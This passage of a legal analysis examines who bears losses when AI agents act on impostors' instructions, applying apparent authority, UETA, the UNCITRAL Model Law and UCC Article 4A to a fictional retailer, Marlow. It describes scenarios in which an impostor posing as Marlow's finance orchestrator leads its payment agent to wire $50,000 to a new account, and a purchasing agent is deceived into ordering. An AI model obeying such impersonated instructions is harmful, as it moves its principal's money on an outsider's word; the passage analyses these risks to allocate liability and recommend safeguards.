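The supplier probably bears this loss. Marlow did nothing that section 9 could attribute to it, and the impostor's claim can't create apparent authority. An Agent Card with Marlow's name and logo copied onto it doesn't help the supplier either, since Marlow didn't publish that card.

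Marlow could bear the loss instead if its own conduct made the claim believable. Suppose the order came from a former contractor's agent, and Marlow had never cancelled the contractor's access token. If the supplier's software checked the token and found it valid, the supplier could argue that the contractor still had apparent authority.

A stolen key is a harder case. If Marlow had left its signing key in a public database, as Moltbook did with its agents' keys, the supplier could argue estoppel. It would have to show that Marlow was careless and that the supplier was justified in relying on the order. That argument would be weak if thieves had broken into a well-protected server to get the key. A valid signature would also be evidence under section 9 that Marlow sent the order, but Marlow could respond with evidence of the theft.

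Some other countries may give the supplier more protection. UNCITRAL's older Model Law on Electronic Commerce, which more than 90 states have enacted, contains a rule that can let a recipient treat a message as coming from the named sender even after proof that someone else sent it. Countries can change the text when they enact it, so the supplier's protection depends on the local version.

UETA has a separate rule for messages that change in transit. Suppose Marlow orders 100 kettles and a dishonest broker changes the number to 1,000. If the two companies had agreed to sign and check their messages, and the supplier skipped a check that would have revealed the change, Marlow could avoid the altered order. The rule doesn't cover the deceived purchasing agent, because the supplier received exactly what Marlow's agent sent.

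### Whether a machine can reasonably believe a claim

The contractor's token raises a problem for the supplier. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) explains that actual authority depends on the legal agent's reasonable belief, and apparent authority on the third party's. Nobody at the supplier read the contractor's message, so it isn't obvious that anyone held either belief.

A court could decide that apparent authority requires a human to believe the agent was authorized. A supplier would then lose the doctrine's protection as soon as it automated its sales, even if its software checked customers more carefully than its staff had. That would fit poorly with UETA and the UNCITRAL Model Law, which are both meant to give automated contracts the same legal force as others.

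A court would do better to ask what a reasonable business would have concluded from the information its system had. It could consider which evidence the system checked, how reliable that evidence was and whether the supplier should have required more, without having to decide whether a language model has beliefs. A token that software had verified against Marlow's known key would be good evidence, unlike a name in a message.

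If a supplier let a model decide from tone alone whether it was dealing with Marlow, the supplier would struggle to show that its reliance was reasonable, especially if it knew of Ye and colleagues' findings on style.

*Quoine* supports looking at the people behind the software, but the programs in that case were deterministic. The same input always gave the same output, so their programmer could in principle work out in advance which offers they would make. The developer of an agent built on a language model usually can't predict its actions this way, because the agent may act on a message in one run and not in the next.

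UNCITRAL considered a general rule on state of mind. One suggestion was to infer a person's state of mind from how they designed the system and the circumstances in which they deployed it. The commission left the rule out because national laws and situations vary widely, so judges will have to decide which facts matter.

Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* quotes the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm can't supply the intention that a contract requires. On this view, Marlow might not be bound by an order if it had told its purchasing agent only to "keep the shop stocked". But a supplier can't see those instructions, so a rule that depended on them would make it risky to accept any order from an agent.

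### A payment made on a forged instruction

In the third case, the impostor again poses as Marlow's finance orchestrator, but this time tells Marlow's payment agent to send $50,000 to a new account. The agent logs in to the bank with Marlow's genuine credentials, and the bank sends the money.

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states adopt with small variations, governs most transfers that businesses make through US banks. Under the version in the Arizona Legislature's *Authorized and verified payment orders*, a payment order binds the customer if the customer authorized it or is responsible for it under agency law.

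An unauthorized order can bind a bank's customer if the bank and the customer had agreed on a security procedure for checking orders. The procedure must be a commercially reasonable protection against unauthorized orders. The bank must also prove that it acted in good faith, followed the procedure and obeyed any written limits the customer had set on which orders the bank could accept.

Marlow therefore probably bears the loss. The bank checked the credentials it had agreed to check, and they were genuine. It could not have known that Marlow's agent had obeyed an impostor.

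Article 4A has an exception that can return the loss to the bank. Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-203* (2025) gives the version that took effect in New York on 3 June 2026. In broad terms, the customer must prove that the order was not caused by either of these:

- a person whom the customer had entrusted with payment orders or the security procedure
- a person who had gained access to the customer's transmitting facilities, or had obtained information from a source the customer controlled that helped to defeat the procedure

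Marlow would struggle to prove this, because the order went out through its own system. Marlow could argue that the impostor only sent a message, without breaking in or learning a password, and that a payment agent isn't a "person". A court might answer that someone who can make the payment agent send money has gained access to Marlow's transmitting facilities. The court might also treat the order as Marlow's own, in which case the exception wouldn't apply.

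The exception applies regardless of fault. If a thief takes the bank credentials from Marlow's server, Marlow bears the loss however well it protected them. If the thief instead used a stolen key to order kettles, estoppel would make Marlow responsible only if it had been at least careless. A company can therefore be responsible for a fraudulent payment when it wouldn't be responsible for a fraudulent purchase.

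The result would change if the bank had skipped part of the procedure, such as a phone call to Marlow's finance director for any payment above $25,000. It would also change if the impostor had sent the order directly to the bank, using information stolen from the bank itself.

Marlow could also argue that the procedure wasn't commercially reasonable, because it let one agent approve a large payment to a new account. This argument would be much weaker if Marlow had turned down a safer procedure the bank offered.

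### How useful agency law is for AI agents

Lawyers disagree about how far the old doctrines should guide new rules. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) use agency law to identify the harms that designers should prevent. They reject applying it directly to software and favor programming interfaces that restrict what an agent can do. For example, Marlow's purchasing system could refuse any order above a fixed amount, which would be more dependable than punishing a buyer afterwards.

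In their 2025 paper, the same two researchers point out that computer science has concentrated on the relationship between an agent and its user and neglected the outsiders the agent deals with. Agency law encourages disclosure of the principal's identity so that an outsider can decide whether to do business and knows whom to hold responsible. The supplier in the second case needed this information in a form it could verify.

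In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) also finds agency law useful for identifying problems, such as how much discretion an agent should have and whose interests it serves. But Kolt doubts that the usual remedies will work. Incentives may not influence software as they do people, and monitoring and enforcement may fail when agents act very quickly and nobody can interpret their decisions. For example, Marlow's purchasing agent could place hundreds of orders before a manager read the first one.

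None of the three scholars expects legal penalties to discipline a program, so their positions are closer than they look. They differ more on how far existing engineering can do so instead. Desai and Riedl are fairly confident that it can, while Kolt argues for new technical and legal infrastructure that makes agents visible and assigns liability for them. A spending limit partly addresses Kolt's concern about speed.

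Gabison and Xian (2025) argue in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that current agents don't meet the criteria for a normal legal agent, because they can't consent to the relationship and behave too inconsistently. They also discuss other grounds for liability. A company might be negligent in selecting or supervising an agent, and the maker might be liable for a defective product. Under one economic argument, the loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply.

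For the deceived purchasing agent, that might be the software provider if the platform couldn't authenticate internal messages, or Marlow if it had switched authentication off. Gabison and Xian note that providers can't foresee every use of their products and recommend that providers and users divide the risk by contract. Such a contract wouldn't bind the supplier, who could still claim payment from Marlow.

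South and colleagues argue that their delegation tokens would reduce the need for apparent authority, because an outsider could verify an agent's authority instead of relying on appearances. They compare the tokens to the agreed security procedures that UETA encourages.

The tokens would help most in the second case, where the supplier's software could reject any buyer without a token from Marlow. Once such tokens became common, a supplier that didn't ask for one would also find it harder to show that its belief was reasonable. But a token is a statement by the principal, so it can create apparent authority. If Marlow's token allowed orders up to $10,000 and Marlow had privately set a limit of $5,000, the supplier could probably rely on the higher figure. The token also wouldn't protect Marlow if its own purchasing agent were deceived, because that agent would present a genuine token.

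Blycha and colleagues argue that technical authorization doesn't show who is legally responsible for an agent or whether someone validly granted its authority. They propose a register that links every agent to an identified legal person. The supplier could use it to find out whom to sue, but not to detect that an impostor had deceived a registered agent. They propose the register for their own system, which hasn't yet been tested empirically.

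### Recent cases and proposed rules

Blycha and colleagues cite two related US cases. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in July 2024 that a claim could proceed on the theory that a company selling AI screening tools had acted as an employer's agent. The alleged agent was the company, so the ruling doesn't make software a legal agent.

The other is California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026 after the attack on Hugging Face and other alleged incidents. It tests whether OpenAI had adequate safeguards for its models and agents. A ruling could influence what courts expect of companies that run agents, but the case doesn't concern a business that relied on an impostor's order.

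The European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts model laws, adopted rules in 2025 for digital assistants that make consumer contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, have since drafted terms for contracts between businesses. The institute had not approved the May 2026 draft when they circulated it, and the terms would bind only companies that include them in their contracts.

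Neither the two US cases nor *Moffatt* or *Quoine* decides whether an order from a deceived agent counts as its owner's act. Marlow can reduce this uncertainty through its agreements, because Article 4A and the UNCITRAL Model Law both give effect to procedures the parties have chosen. Its contract with the supplier could require a second approval for large orders or new delivery addresses and state who pays if Marlow's genuine agent places an order on an impostor's instructions.
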